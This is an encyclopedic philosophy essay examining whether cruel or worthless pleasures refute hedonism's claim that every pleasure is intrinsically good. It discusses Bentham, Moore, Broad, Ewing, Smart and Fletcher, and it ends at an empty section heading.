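# Pleasures in cruelty or worthless things as a test of whether pleasure is good in itself

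## Pleasure, intrinsic goodness and how the test works

Hedonism about value is the view that all pleasure is good in itself, all pain is bad in itself, and nothing else is good or bad in itself. Epicurus defended it in antiquity, Plato and Aristotle criticised it, and the English utilitarians took it up in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The utilitarian legal reformer Jeremy Bentham applied it even to cruelty in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). In a footnote to the tenth chapter, he writes of the pleasure a man takes in the thought of his adversary's pain that "even this wretched pleasure, taken by itself, is good", and that until its bad consequences arrive "it is as good as any other that is not more intense".

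Many philosophers think hedonism is wrong to hold that every pleasure is good in itself, and they use cases of cruel and worthless pleasure to argue this. Cruel pleasure is pleasure in another's suffering, real or imagined. Worthless pleasure is pleasure in something trivial, pointless or degrading that harms nobody. If even one pleasure of either kind is not good in itself, hedonism as Bentham understood it is false.

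Bentham attached the footnote to an argument about motives. He says that a motive is at bottom a pleasure or a pain that a person expects from acting, and that "every sort of pleasure" is in itself a good. He concludes that no sort of motive is bad in itself, and that we can call a motive good or bad only on account of its effects. In his example, a boy reads an improving book, then spins a top, then lets a mad ox loose in a crowd. The motive may be curiosity each time, and only the results differ. In the footnote he extends the point to malice. He concedes that malicious pleasure may be faint and short, and that it must be impure, by which he means that pain is likely to follow it. His only argument that every sort of pleasure is good is that otherwise the words good and evil would have no meaning, and a critic can reject that.

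### Two distinctions in value

A thing has intrinsic value if it is good for its own sake, apart from what it leads to. It has instrumental value if it is good because of what it causes or prevents. *Hedonism* (Heathwood 2013) gives the example of medicine, which is good only for what it brings, such as health. One way to find intrinsic value is to keep asking why something is good. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), helping people in need is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good because it pleases them. If asked what is good about their being pleased, a person may reply that it just is good. A hedonist thinks that every such chain of reasons ends in pleasure or the absence of pain.

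The same thing can be good in one of these ways and bad in the other. The pain of a dog bite is bad in itself but useful if it teaches someone to keep away from the dog. Bentham's malicious pleasure is the reverse, good in itself but bad in its effects. In *Hedonism*, Tilley (2012) likewise says that sadistic pleasures are normally bad because they contribute to deeds that reduce pleasure overall, and that this does not refute the claim that they are good in themselves.

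The other distinction is between what is good for someone and what is good impersonally. Something is good for a person, or adds to their welfare or well-being, if it makes their life go better. It has impersonal value if it makes the world better. The two usually go together, but Heathwood notes that a benefit to an undeserving person can be an exception. For example, a villain's good health is good for the villain, but one can deny that it makes the world better.

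Hedonism can be a theory of welfare or a theory of impersonal value. Sumner (1992) calls the two logically "quite distinct", although the classical utilitarians thought them closely connected. The claim that a torturer's enjoyment does not improve the world therefore leaves open whether the torturer is better off for it.

### What the test targets

Fletcher (2008), in *The Consistency of Qualitative Hedonism*, breaks hedonism about value into three claims. He writes "final value" where other authors write "intrinsic value", and with that change of wording the claims are:

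- HP1: Only pleasures and pains have intrinsic value or disvalue.
- HP2: Every pleasure has intrinsic value.
- HP3: Every pain has intrinsic disvalue.

Cruel and worthless pleasures are a problem for HP2, the universal claim. They don't count against the claim that nothing except pleasure is good, which belongs with HP1. A critic of that claim needs a case where something other than pleasure seems to matter. The British philosopher W. D. Ross supplied one in 1930 by imagining two universes with equal amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In one the virtuous are happy and the vicious miserable, and in the other it is the reverse. Ross thought the first was plainly better and concluded that the fit between pleasure and virtue must be good in its own right.

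Neither claim entails the other. Someone who thinks that knowledge is good in itself, and that every pleasure is too, rejects HP1 but accepts HP2. Someone who thinks that only innocent pleasures are good, and that nothing else is, accepts HP1 but rejects HP2, though it is disputed whether this view still counts as hedonism. G. E. Moore, whose *Principia Ethica* (1903) did much to make hedonism unpopular, was careful to distinguish the two claims. In the fifth chapter, "Ethics in Relation to Conduct", he says that he has so far tried to establish only "that pleasure is not the sole good", which is compatible with every pleasure being good.

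Some philosophers defend the universal claim directly, including Rachels (1998), who argues in *Hedonic Value* that pleasures have value even when they are undeserved or their objects are bad.

### Pleasures with and without an object

Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, separates simple pleasures from intentional pleasures. Simple pleasures are unstructured sensations, such as those of taste and touch. Intentional pleasures have an object, so one is pleased by something, or pleased that something is so, for instance that a friend got a promotion. "Intentional" is a technical term here, meaning that the state is about something, as a belief or a hope is, and has nothing to do with doing things on purpose.

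Only an intentional pleasure, meaning one that is about something, plainly has an object that could be cruel or worthless. Delight at a rival's illness is about the illness, but the warmth of a bath is not about anything. A pleasure can also have a bad cause without having a bad object. Suppose someone warms himself at a fire of stolen furniture without thinking about the theft. He enjoys the heat, and the theft is only part of what caused it. If he enjoys the owner's loss, his pleasure is cruel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* distinguishes objections that cite something bad as the cause of a pleasure from those that cite something bad as its object.

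The object of a pleasure need not exist. In the encyclopedia's example, Al Gore might for a time have enjoyed his victory in the 2000 presidential election, which he did not win. Similarly, a person can enjoy suffering that never took place. A critic can therefore test whether pleasure is good in itself by describing a cruel pleasure that has no victim, so that a victim's pain does not affect the judgment.

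A separate debate, with confusingly similar vocabulary, concerns what makes an experience pleasant. On the felt-quality theory, pleasure is a single distinctive feeling that many different activities cause. On the attitudinal theory, as Heathwood uses the term, an experience is pleasant because the person having it likes it. This applies to the bath too, because the bather likes the sensation of warmth. But the liking is an attitude to the bather's own experience, and it would be odd to call warmth a cruel or worthless thing to like. So it does not follow from the attitudinal theory that every pleasure is a candidate for the test.

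The felt-quality theory gives the hedonist a reply. If cruel pleasure consists of a feeling plus a thought about somebody's pain, the hedonist can say that everything objectionable is in the thought and that the feeling is good. Critics will answer that the delight is *in* the pain, so anyone who separates the feeling from the thought is no longer describing cruel pleasure.

### The argument and its three strengths

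The argument against the universal claim is short.

1. This is a pleasure.
2. It is not intrinsically good.
3. So not every pleasure is intrinsically good.

The argument is valid, so one good counterexample is enough to refute hedonism. Because hedonists make a claim about pleasure as such, an imagined case works as well as a real one. Hedonists must therefore dispute a premise. Some deny the first and say that the case does not really involve pleasure. More often they deny the second, as Bentham did, and say that the pleasure is good. A third reply distinguishes two kinds of goodness in the second premise, so that the pleasure is good for the person who has it but does not make the world better.

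Critics have meant at least three different things by the second premise, and the differences matter a good deal. Suppose a runner is pleased to hear that her rival has broken an ankle. Suppose also that the rival's suffering counts as −20, and that a pleasure as great as the runner's would normally count as +10. For a hedonist like Bentham, the total is −10.

| What the critic says about the pleasure | Example of its value | Total |
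|---|---|---|
| It is less good than an innocent pleasure of the same size | +5 | −15 |
| It has no value | 0 | −20 |
| It is bad | −5 | −25 |

The numbers are only for illustration. A critic who says "less good" can accept the universal claim, because +5 is still good. The critic has refuted a further claim, made by Bentham and other quantitative hedonists, that the value of a pleasure depends on its quantity alone. John Stuart Mill had already given up that claim, since he thought some pleasures were higher in quality than others.

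The claim that the pleasure has no value and the claim that it is bad both contradict HP2, but the second goes further. If a pleasure can be bad in itself, then pain is not the only thing that is bad in itself, which contradicts another part of hedonism as usually stated. HP1 in Fletcher's wording is compatible even with this, since it requires only that value and disvalue belong to pleasures and pains. The German philosopher Franz Brentano held the strongest view, that pleasure in the bad lacks value and also has disvalue.

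A stronger premise proves more but is harder to defend. It is fairly easy to believe that the runner's pleasure adds nothing worth having, but harder to believe that the world would have been better if she had heard the news and felt nothing, since the ankle is broken either way.

### Isolation and difference

How is anyone supposed to tell whether a pleasure is good in itself? Philosophers mostly rely on two thought experiments.

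The first is the isolation test, which Moore made famous. One imagines that the thing exists "in absolute isolation" and asks whether its existence would still be good. A pile of banknotes would be worthless in a world with nothing for sale and nobody to spend them, so money has no intrinsic value. If one imagines the pleasure of a hot bath without the clean skin and the good night's sleep that follow, most people will say that something good is left. With an intentional pleasure such as pleasure in cruelty, one can also remove the victim and the consequences, but the thought of the victim has to stay, because without it this would be a different pleasure. Moore later asked what we should think of a universe that contained nothing but cruel enjoyment.

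People who run the test disagree about the result. Tilley reports that Ralph Blake, an American defender of hedonism, argued that sadistic pleasure seems to lack value until we isolate it from the deeds that usually go with it, and then seems good. Tilley concludes that such experiments give different people different results, and so neither prove nor disprove hedonism. *Testing for intrinsic value, for us as we are* (2023), an article in the journal *Inquiry*, raises the more basic worry that ordinary people find it very difficult to set aside every thought of good consequences and judge what remains. If so, many reported verdicts about isolated pleasures may also reflect thoughts about their consequences.

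The second thought experiment, the difference test, compares two cases that differ only in whether the thing in question is present. For example, two passengers sit on the same delayed train for an hour. One enjoys the view of the river and the other feels nothing much, and they get off in the same mood with the same evening ahead of them. If the first passenger's hour was better, the pleasure must be the reason. Ross's pair of universes is a test of this kind, except that the universes differ in whether pleasure goes to the virtuous.

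The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* describes another case, which the philosopher Shelly Kagan devised. Two businessmen have equally long and pleasant lives, but one wrongly believes that his colleagues respect him and that his wife loves him. Nearly everyone judges the deceived man's life to be worse, although he never finds out.

The same encyclopedia entry warns that people tend to treat any extra item as a bonus and choose the life that has it in case it is worth something. This objection is fair when a critic adds knowledge or friendship to a life to show that they have value. It helps a hedonist much less with cruel pleasure, where the extra item is the pleasure itself. The bias should make people too ready to call that pleasure good, yet many call it worthless or bad.

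The two tests also suit different ideas of intrinsic value. On what Hurka calls the strict view, a thing's intrinsic value can depend only on what it is like apart from its relations to anything else, and isolation is the obvious way to check. On the looser view Hurka adopts, a thing's intrinsic value is its share of the world's goodness, even if that share depends on its relations. If pleasure is good only when a virtuous person has it, its goodness can be intrinsic only on the looser view. A difference test can detect this conditional value, but it shows only that adding the pleasure changed the total value. The change may lie in the pleasure or in how it combines with everything else, as when laughter spoils a funeral though nothing is wrong with the laughter itself.

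### Goodness and rightness

Hedonism about value is a view about what is good, and it does not by itself settle which acts are right. Fletcher shows this by combining HP1 to HP3 with two opposed theories of right action. One is Benthamite utilitarianism, on which everyone ought to produce as much net pleasure as possible. The other is Robert Nozick's theory, on which people have rights that no one may violate, however good the results. Fletcher admits that the second combination is unusual but thinks it is coherent. Someone who accepted it would say that a torturer's pleasure is good in itself but that it is wrong to torture people to get it.

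Everyone in this debate agrees that torture is wrong, but that judgement is not the second premise of the argument. Neither is the familiar objection that, for utilitarians, a large enough crowd of delighted spectators could make it right to torment one victim. The conclusion that the torment is right depends on the utilitarian's view of what is right as well as the hedonist's view of what is good. Someone who accepted Bentham's view of pleasure and Nozick's view of rights would think the spectators' pleasure good in itself but would still stop the torment.

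## Moore's argument that pleasure in cruelty is bad in itself

Moore argues against claims like Bentham's in the sixth chapter of *Principia Ethica*, *The Ideal*, where he tries to say which things are good or bad in themselves, and to what degree. He thinks the greatest goods are personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty. In each, a person is aware of an object and has a fitting emotion towards it, and neither the awareness nor the emotion is worth much without the other. He thinks most great evils have the same structure but with the wrong emotion, as when a person enjoys or admires something evil or ugly, or hates something good or beautiful. Moore uses cruelty as an example of enjoying what is evil, because a cruel person enjoys other people's pain.

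Moore says he tried in the earlier chapters to establish only that pleasure is not the sole good. He makes a much stronger claim about cruelty, which is that the enjoyment is part of what makes it bad.

### The universe of cruel minds

Moore first imagines a man whose mind holds nothing but cruelty, in its worst form, and then a whole universe of such minds. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Suppose a universe contains only minds absorbed in cruelty, with no hope that any of them will ever attend to anything else.
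2. That universe would be worse than no universe at all.
3. Nothing else exists there, or ever will, for the cruelty to damage.
4. So cruelty is bad in itself, and not only as a means.
5. Enjoying other people's pain is essential to cruelty.
6. So at least one kind of enjoyment is bad in itself.

Moore leaves step 3 unstated, but he needs it to get from the judgment about the universe to the claim about cruelty. A hedonist has to reject step 2. If these minds feel keen delight and no pain, then on Bentham's view their universe is better than nothing, and it would be better still if the delight were keener.

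Moore gives no argument for step 2 and says only that he thinks we cannot avoid it. This fits his general view of ethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), he held that we recognise basic truths about goodness directly, and in his preface he called it a sign of "confusion" to argue for them from other premises. He still spends much of his discussion of cruelty trying to show that nobody can explain the verdict away.

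Step 6 does not strictly follow from steps 4 and 5. A bad thing can have a harmless part, so cruelty might be bad while the enjoyment in it is not. Moore himself says that evils of this kind always seem to include "some specific emotion" that plays no similar part in any good thing, and that its presence makes the whole worse. He does not name the emotion, though in cruelty it might be something like gloating. A defender of the universal claim could attribute the badness to this emotion rather than to the pleasure. To rule this out, Moore has to show that the delight itself makes things worse.

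### Whether we are really condemning the victim's pain

Moore considers another objection, that we may recoil from the cruel universe because we are thinking of its victims and are really condemning their pain. His description leaves it unclear whether anyone in this universe suffers. A mind wholly absorbed in cruelty could not also be in agony, and there are no other minds. But the objection is fair, because a reader may well picture victims anyway.

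Moore claims that if the victim's pain stays the same, "the greater the delight in its contemplation, the worse the state of things". He also claims that cruelty is equally odious "whether the pain contemplated really exists or is purely imaginary".

Suppose, for example, that a victim's pain counts as −20, and that a faint delight would normally count as +2 and a keen one as +10. Three people judge the same cases. The first thinks the pain is bad and the delight has no value either way, the second is a hedonist, and the third agrees with Moore. For simplicity, assume the third person counts the delight as bad by the same amount that the hedonist counts it as good.

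| Who is judging | Real pain, faint delight | Real pain, keen delight | Imaginary pain, keen delight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who condemns only the pain | −20 | −20 | 0 |
| A hedonist | −18 | −10 | +10 |
| A follower of Moore | −22 | −30 | −10 |

Only a follower of Moore thinks that a situation gets worse as the delight in cruelty grows, or that anything is bad when the victim's pain is imaginary. So if readers share these judgements, the victim's pain cannot explain them.

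Moore needs both claims. If he had only the claim about greater delight, an opponent could say that delight is bad only when somebody really suffers, perhaps because it insults the victim. The claim about imaginary pain rules this out, but on its own it would let an opponent say that the thought of the pain or the wish for it is bad, and that the delight makes no difference. Together, the claims imply that the delight itself is bad, whether or not there is a victim.

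Moore makes a stronger claim about imaginary pain than his argument requires. He says the cruelty is *equally* bad when the pain is unreal, but it would refute the universal claim even if it were only somewhat bad. The equality also fits awkwardly with the rest of the chapter. Elsewhere in *The Ideal* he imagines a person who enjoys beautiful scenery and admirable company for all eternity, although none of it exists, and he thinks this much worse than enjoying the real thing. He thinks compassion for real suffering is better, as a whole, than compassion for imaginary suffering, and that hating a good thing is worse when one rightly believes it exists. But he finds cruelty and other enjoyments of what is evil or ugly equally bad whether or not one rightly believes that their object exists. The mismatch would not have troubled him, since he says we have no right to expect ethical truths to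 be symmetrical.

The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad (1930), in *Five Types of Ethical Theory*, restates the case with some useful changes. He describes malice as pleasure at another man's *undeserved* misfortunes. Moore had written of other people's pain in general, but he also believes that punishing a vicious person can improve the state of things. Someone pleased to see a murderer sentenced may therefore be enjoying something that Moore thinks makes matters better. Broad's restriction removes such cases. Broad also sets consequences aside without imagining a separate universe. He asks us to suppose we were quite sure that malice could never achieve anything, and thinks we would still condemn it.

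Broad then argues that the badness of malice depends on the combination of pleasantness with its object, someone's misfortune. Neither is enough by itself, since many pleasant states are good and a sorrowful thought about the same misfortune would not be bad. (He writes "happiness" at this point, evidently by a slip.) He doesn't consider someone who thinks of the misfortune and feels nothing. If that indifference is also bad, then some of the badness of malice doesn't depend on the pleasure.

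### What the cruel person believes

Moore also thinks it matters what cruel people believe about the value of what they enjoy. Three spectators might be equally delighted by a flogging. One never considers whether pain is good or bad, another knows that it is bad, and the third sincerely believes that it is good. Moore thinks the second and third are both in a considerably worse state than the first.

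Moore's view of the man who knows better is easy to accept, but his view of the man who is mistaken is harder, because we often treat a sincere mistake as an excuse. Moore himself introduces the point with "strangely enough". He thinks that false judgements have the opposite effect in people who hate what is good. Someone who despises a kind act because he wrongly thinks it contemptible is in a less bad state than he would be without that mistake.

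Moore means only mistakes about value. If spectators enjoy a staged flogging that they believe is real, their mistake is about the facts, and on his view their enjoyment is just as bad as if the flogging were real.

A hedonist can't accept any of this as a claim about intrinsic value, because the three spectators feel the same amount of pleasure. But the hedonist can say that the spectators' beliefs affect how much we should blame them, or how likely they are to do harm later.

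### Pain as a great evil, pleasure as a slight good

Moore says that consciousness of intense pain can be a great evil by itself, but that consciousness of pleasure, however intense, is not a great good by itself, "even if it has some slight intrinsic value". As the Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out, most hedonists had held that a pleasure is exactly as good as an equally intense pain is bad. Its example is Henry Sidgwick, the leading utilitarian of the generation before Moore. Some later writers have agreed with Moore that an intense pain is worse than an equally intense pleasure is good. This gives only limited support to his low estimate of pleasure, because someone can believe it and still think a great pleasure is very good.

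Pleasure and pain also affect the value of a whole differently. Pleasure in a beautiful object adds far more value to the whole than the pleasure would have alone. Pain added to a bad state of mind tends to make the whole less bad, and Moore uses this to defend retributive punishment. If a cruel man suffers for his cruelty, there are two evils instead of one, but together they may be less bad than the cruelty would be unpunished, provided the pain is not too intense.

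Moore argues that we cannot assume that adding pleasure always improves a state or that adding pain always makes it worse. The pleasantness of a state "may even add positively to its vileness". His example is a villain whose hatred succeeds and who takes the keenest delight in it. Moore says that the delight makes the hatred no less vile, and that only a prejudice in favour of pleasure would make anyone think it did. He then claims that adding pleasure to any evil state of this sort always makes the whole worse.

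The asymmetry makes Moore's verdict on the cruel universe easier to believe. If pleasure alone is worth very little, there is almost no good to weigh against the cruelty. But he cannot use the asymmetry as a premise against hedonists, who think intense pleasure is a great good.

Moore's argument also leaves hedonists a reply. Moore holds that a part keeps its own value inside any whole it belongs to. So if the bare feeling of pleasure has a slight positive value, it keeps that value even in a torturer, and the whole state of being delighted by pain is what is bad. Moore doubts that the feeling has any value apart from its object. But if it does, a hedonist who uses "pleasure" to mean only the feeling can still claim that all pleasure is good in itself. The argument refutes that claim only if "pleasure" means enjoyment *of something*.

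Broad gives a reason to think that nobody can assess the bare feeling. He says that no experience could be pleasant and have no other quality, just as nothing could be black without having some shape and size. He uses this against hedonists, who therefore can't claim to see by inspection that pleasantness alone makes an experience good. He adds that even if every difference in value between experiences came from a difference in pleasantness, pleasantness might make an experience good only in combination with some other quality. He compares this to a pendulum, where changing the mass of the bob does not change the time of the swing, but a bob with no mass would not swing at all. The point about inspection is just as awkward for Moore, because his low estimate of pleasure alone is also a judgement about something that nobody has ever had.

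### Whether the verdict is stable

Moore's imagined universe is strange to judge, because its minds have never attended to anything except other people's pain and may not know what pain is. If they have felt pain themselves, the universe has contained pain, and a hedonist can say that this pain is what is bad in it. If they have not, it is unclear what they are delighted by.

Part of our reaction may also come from the monotony of Moore's universe rather than its cruelty. A universe of minds that think forever about nothing but the taste of peaches might seem dismal too. But it would be odd to call that universe worse than nothing, so monotony probably does not explain our whole verdict on the cruel one.

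Moore himself changed his verdict when using the isolation test. In the third chapter of *Principia* he imagined a beautiful world with no minds in it and judged its existence better than that of an ugly one. By the sixth chapter he thought that beauty alone had little value and perhaps none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, he implicitly denied in *Ethics* (1912) that it had any. This change over nine years is a reason not to put too much trust in a single verdict about an imagined world. Philosophers also disagree about the cruel universe. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart later imagined a universe containing only a deluded sadist and thought this universe better than an empty one.

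The British philosopher A. C. Ewing (1948), in *Utilitarianism*, offers a case that is much easier to imagine. Two men feel equal pleasure at the same moment, one while enjoying the company of friends he loves and the other while torturing enemies he hates. Leaving out everything that follows, Ewing thinks it plain that the torturer's state of mind at that moment is much less desirable. He says the same of a witch doctor who roasts images of his enemies over a slow fire and wrongly believes that this hurts them.

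Both men are recognisable, and we don't have to imagine a universe containing nothing but one man's state of mind. But the comparison supports a weaker conclusion, because one state of mind can be less desirable than another and still be good. If we accept Ewing's verdict, it refutes the view that the value of a pleasure depends on its quantity alone, but not the claim that all pleasure is good in itself. To refute that claim, a critic needs to know whether the torturer's pleasure has positive or negative value, which Moore's comparison with no universe at all was meant to settle.

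The claim about greater delight can answer that question without an imaginary universe. If adding delight makes a state of things worse, the delight counts against it, and we don't have to compare that state with nothing existing at all. So the argument depends more on this claim than on the imaginary universe.

### Value or character

When people agree that more delight is worse, they may be judging the person. A man who is thrilled by suffering seems worse than one who is faintly amused by it, and Moore calls cruelty "vile" and "odious", words we use of people. A hedonist can accept that the thrilled man has a worse character, explain this by the harm such characters do, and still hold that his pleasure is good. Fletcher likewise argues that our intuitions about malicious pleasure may be misleading.

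We can separate our judgement of a person's character from our judgement of his pleasure by keeping the character fixed and changing only the feeling. Suppose a prison guard watches the same prisoner suffer equally on two evenings. On both he wants the man to suffer and would do nothing to stop it. On Monday he has a heavy cold and feels only mild satisfaction, but on Tuesday he is well and is thrilled. His character and the prisoner's suffering are the same on both evenings, so if Tuesday is worse, the extra delight must be what makes it worse.

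This comparison is harder to judge than Moore's. Someone might think that the guard is equally horrible on both evenings and that his cold makes no difference. On that view the extra pleasure has no value, which is still enough to refute the universal claim but contradicts Moore's claim that the pleasure is bad. Someone else may find Tuesday plainly worse, and a hedonist cannot explain that judgement about value by the guard's character.

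One could also reply on Moore's behalf that a judgement of character can itself be a judgement of intrinsic value. Hurka (2001), in *Vices as Higher-level Evils*, treats a vice such as malice as an inappropriate attitude to some other good or evil, and holds that the attitude is itself an intrinsic evil. Moore came close to this view, since he counted delight in evil as bad in itself, though he preferred to define virtues by their good effects. If Hurka is right, a hedonist who says we are only condemning the guard's malice has conceded that something besides pain is bad in itself. To avoid this, the hedonist must also show that malice is bad only because of its effects.

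### Lasciviousness

Moore gives two examples of enjoying what is evil or ugly, cruelty and lasciviousness (lust). He applies the same test to lust, imagining a universe of minds absorbed in it, and concludes with equal confidence that this would be far worse than no universe at all. He again says that more enjoyment makes the state worse.

Few readers now are likely to agree with Moore about lust, and his reasons are weak. He admits that lust is hard to analyse, but says it seems to include awareness of bodily sensations and states whose enjoyment is "certainly an evil in itself". In his terms, this makes lust an admiring contemplation of what is ugly. But he has defined the ugly as whatever it is bad to contemplate with admiration, so calling these sensations and states ugly only repeats that enjoying them is bad. He adds that lust in its worst forms often includes enjoyment of another person's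 lust, and that this is a love of evil. But this assumes that the other person's lust is already evil, which is what he needs to show.

Even at the time, not all of Moore's admirers followed him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, the Bloomsbury Group, a circle of English writers and artists, admired this chapter most, but many of its members put back the eroticism he had left out of his account of love.

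Moore probably mistook distaste for insight. People may do the same whenever they judge pleasures they dislike. In *Evil Pleasure is Good for You!*, Law (2007) describes how some people respond to a woman who says she enjoys performing in pornographic films. They assume she is insincere or deceiving herself, because they have already decided that the work is bad and that only a damaged person could like it.

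At the end of the chapter, Moore says he is content for readers to take his results as illustrating a method more than as giving the correct answer. But he judged lust and cruelty by the same method, so his mistake about lust is a reason to doubt the method as well. Anyone who relies on his verdict about cruelty should be able to say why it is more trustworthy than his verdict about lust.

Moore's argument about cruelty is stronger in one respect than his argument about lust. To condemn lust, he first had to persuade his readers that its object was evil or ugly, and he had no independent argument for that. The object of cruelty is pain, which hedonists already agree is bad in itself. They can still deny that delight in a bad thing is itself bad, but they cannot reject Moore's description of cruelty as enjoyment of an evil the way a modern reader can reject his description of lust.

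## The hedonist reply that only the effects of cruel pleasure are bad

Hedonists can agree with most of what people say against cruelty. They think that the victim's pain is bad in itself, that people who enjoy others' pain are more likely to inflict it, and that such people are dangerous to live with. They deny only that the enjoyment is bad in itself. They say that when we condemn a cruel pleasure, we are really condemning the pain it accompanies, the acts it encourages or the character it reveals.

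Suppose a boy trips another boy at school. The victim's humiliation counts as −30 and the bully's amusement as +5. Because he enjoyed it, the bully does it twice more with the same effects, and the three incidents total −75. If he had felt nothing the first time, he would have stopped there, and the total would have been −30. So a hedonist can say that the bully's first moment of amusement was good in itself, and also that it would have been much better if he had never felt it.

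The reply claims that cruel pleasure is good, as Bentham thought, and that so many people disagree with him because of the bad things surrounding it. Someone could accept this psychological explanation and still think Bentham wrong about value, since people sometimes reach a true conclusion for poor reasons. But hedonists need the explanation too, because Moore asked his readers to set the consequences aside, and many people who do so still find delight in pain bad.

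### Smart's deluded sadist

In his half of *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams 1973), J. J. C. Smart defends utilitarianism. He imagines a universe whose only conscious being is delighted by the false belief that others exist and are suffering terribly. Smart prefers this universe both to an empty one and to one whose only inhabitant has the same false beliefs but grieves. The sadist is happy, he says, and since nobody else exists, "what harm can he do?"

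Smart's case is a clearer test than Moore's universe of cruel minds because Smart says outright that the victims do not exist. But Smart's question about harm does not answer Moore, who thought delight in pain was bad even when it hurts nobody. Smart's verdict is correct only if the sadist's happiness is good and nothing else in the sadist's universe outweighs it, and Moore would deny this.

Many readers will find it hard to rank the sadist above the grieving being. We hope that anyone who believed others were in torment would grieve, yet a hedonist has to count grief as the worst response of all. In the hedonist's favor, if we could send the grieving being a message, the kind thing would be to tell him that nobody is suffering. His grief is admirable but painful, and it does nobody any good. The hedonist can say that we admire it because, in our own universe, people who grieve over suffering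 often try to relieve it.

Smart admits that it is hard not to feel immediate repugnance at the sadist, and he tries to explain this reaction. If we had received an electric shock every time we tasted cheese as children, we would now find cheese disgusting. In the same way, he says, we find sadists repugnant because in our universe they "invariably do harm". He thinks we would feel better disposed towards them in a universe where strange psychological laws always made their schemes misfire and do good.

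Smart adds that we use the word "bad" both for what we dislike in itself and for what we dislike because of its results. We can easily tell the two apart when a state of mind, such as ambition, sometimes leads to good and sometimes to harm, but we can easily confuse them when it almost always leads to harm. Once we allow for this, Smart thinks, it no longer seems so absurd that no pleasure is bad in itself.

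Smart's point about language supports his reply, but his story about cheese does not. Someone who has been conditioned by electric shocks to dislike cheese really does dislike its taste, and will go on disliking it after the shocks stop. He isn't confusing this with a dislike of the shocks. If our repugnance at sadism is like this, then we dislike sadism itself, and the harm that sadists do only explains how we came to dislike it.

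This is awkward for Smart because he thinks that calling a state of affairs good mainly expresses approval of it. He asks whether we have an unfavourable attitude to some pleasures even when we disregard their consequences. If we do, it hardly matters how we acquired that attitude. Smart says that reconditioning might remove our repugnance, as pairing cheese with something pleasant could remove a dislike of it. But reconditioning might also stop people minding other people's pain, and Smart would not conclude that the pain was no longer bad.

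A hedonist who thinks that there are facts about value can make better use of the cheese example. On that view, critics offer our repugnance as evidence that the sadist's pleasure is in fact bad. But our repugnance is poor evidence if we would feel it whether or not the pleasure was bad.

Also, we may not confuse the two kinds of dislike as readily as Smart supposes. The pleasure of heroin very often leads to misery, but most people easily separate the pleasure from what follows. They think the drug is so dangerous because it feels wonderful. If regular bad effects were enough to make a pleasure seem bad in itself, the heroin user's pleasure should seem vile too. One obvious difference from cruelty is that the heroin user does not take pleasure *in* the harm. A hedonist might answer that we learn to hate cruelty earlier in life, or that we hate it more because its victims are other people.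 Either could be true, but Smart's explanation needs some addition like these.

### Fletcher's torture cases and the sadistic dentist

Fletcher tries to remove, one at a time, the things that could be distorting our judgement of malicious pleasure. He then asks whether it still seems absurd to call the pleasure good.

He starts with a pair of cases that he thinks is misleading. In one, X plays football with Y for pleasure. In the other, X tortures Y for pleasure and enjoys it so much that the balance of pleasure over pain is greater than in the football match. A hedonist has to say that the torture has the more valuable outcome, which sounds monstrous. But the cases differ in what X does and what Y suffers, as well as in the kind of pleasure X gets, so our horror may have little to do with X's pleasure.

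Fletcher compares two cases in which X tortures Y and Y's pain is −100. X gets no pleasure in one case and 50 units in the other, so for a hedonist the totals are −100 and −50. Because X does the same thing in both cases, the wrongness of torture cannot explain why one outcome would be worse than the other. Moore also held the pain constant and increased the delight, and he thought the delight made things worse. Fletcher thinks that when the cases are compared this way, it is perhaps less counterintuitive to say that the pleasure makes the outcome better.

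Fletcher also stipulates that X's enjoyment does not show. In real life, Y would probably suffer more if he could see X enjoying himself, and readers may keep imagining this extra pain even after Fletcher has told them that the pain is equal.

Fletcher does not discuss one remaining difference between the cases, which is the torturer's motive. Someone who tortures without pleasure must have some other motive, such as obeying orders or getting information, and readers will probably supply one. They may prefer the case without pleasure because they prefer that motive. We can remove this difference by supposing that X expects to enjoy the torture on both occasions but enjoys it on only one.

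Bad character is harder to remove from the example. Fletcher grants that having a personality that can enjoy torture may be seriously bad, and says a hedonist will at least agree that such a personality is likely to cause pain. He borrows Smart's explanation of why the pleasure itself seems bad, and presents it as a series of mistakes. We notice that a trait nearly always does harm, then come to think the trait is bad in itself, and then think the same of the pleasure that goes with it.

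Finally, Fletcher suspects that we are reacting to the needlessness of the pain, since most examples of malicious pleasure involve suffering that serves no purpose. He therefore imagines two dentists who each pull a tooth to spare a patient future toothache, causing the same unavoidable pain. The ordinary dentist feels neither pleasure nor pain at this. The sadistic dentist enjoys the patient's pain, but he hides his enjoyment and works as painlessly as he can. Fletcher says it does not seem "so obviously incorrect" to think that the sadistic dentist's pleasure is good for its own sake.

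He expects some readers to think that the ordinary dentist's extraction is the better outcome, even though it contains less pleasure. He claims only to make malicious pleasure less obviously unacceptable to intuition. He thinks that if it is easier to call the dentist's pleasure good than the torturer's, then some of our resistance in the torture case came from things other than the pleasure. He also says that even if hedonists are wrong to value every malicious pleasure, some malicious pleasures may still have value.

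The dentist does make the hedonist's view easier to believe, but this may be because Fletcher changed the amount of pain as well as its purpose in moving from torture to dentistry. Someone who thinks that delight in an evil is bad in proportion to the evil would expect delight in a sore jaw to be much less bad than delight in torture. To separate the two changes, we can imagine an army surgeon, before anaesthetics, who has to amputate a soldier's leg. The operation is necessary and he works as fast as he can, but the soldier's screams secretly thrill him. The pain has a purpose, like the pain of the extraction, but it is as terrible as torture. Many readers will probably find the surgeon's thrill almost as horrible as the torturer's, which suggests that the needlessness of the pain explains little of why the torturer's delight seems bad.

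The dentists also differ in character, because one is a sadist and the other isn't. This helps Fletcher against readers who prefer the ordinary dentist, since he can say that they are judging the man. But it also means that he never gives a case in which readers can judge the pleasure apart from the man's character.

Even if Fletcher is right that the dentist's malicious pleasure is good, that does not establish hedonism, because hedonists claim that every pleasure is good. A critic can concede the dentist's pleasure and still argue that the torturer's is worthless or bad, which would refute hedonism if true. Fletcher accepts that the dentist case is not enough, and calls it "perhaps" a first step towards a defence.

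### Experiments on everyday sadism

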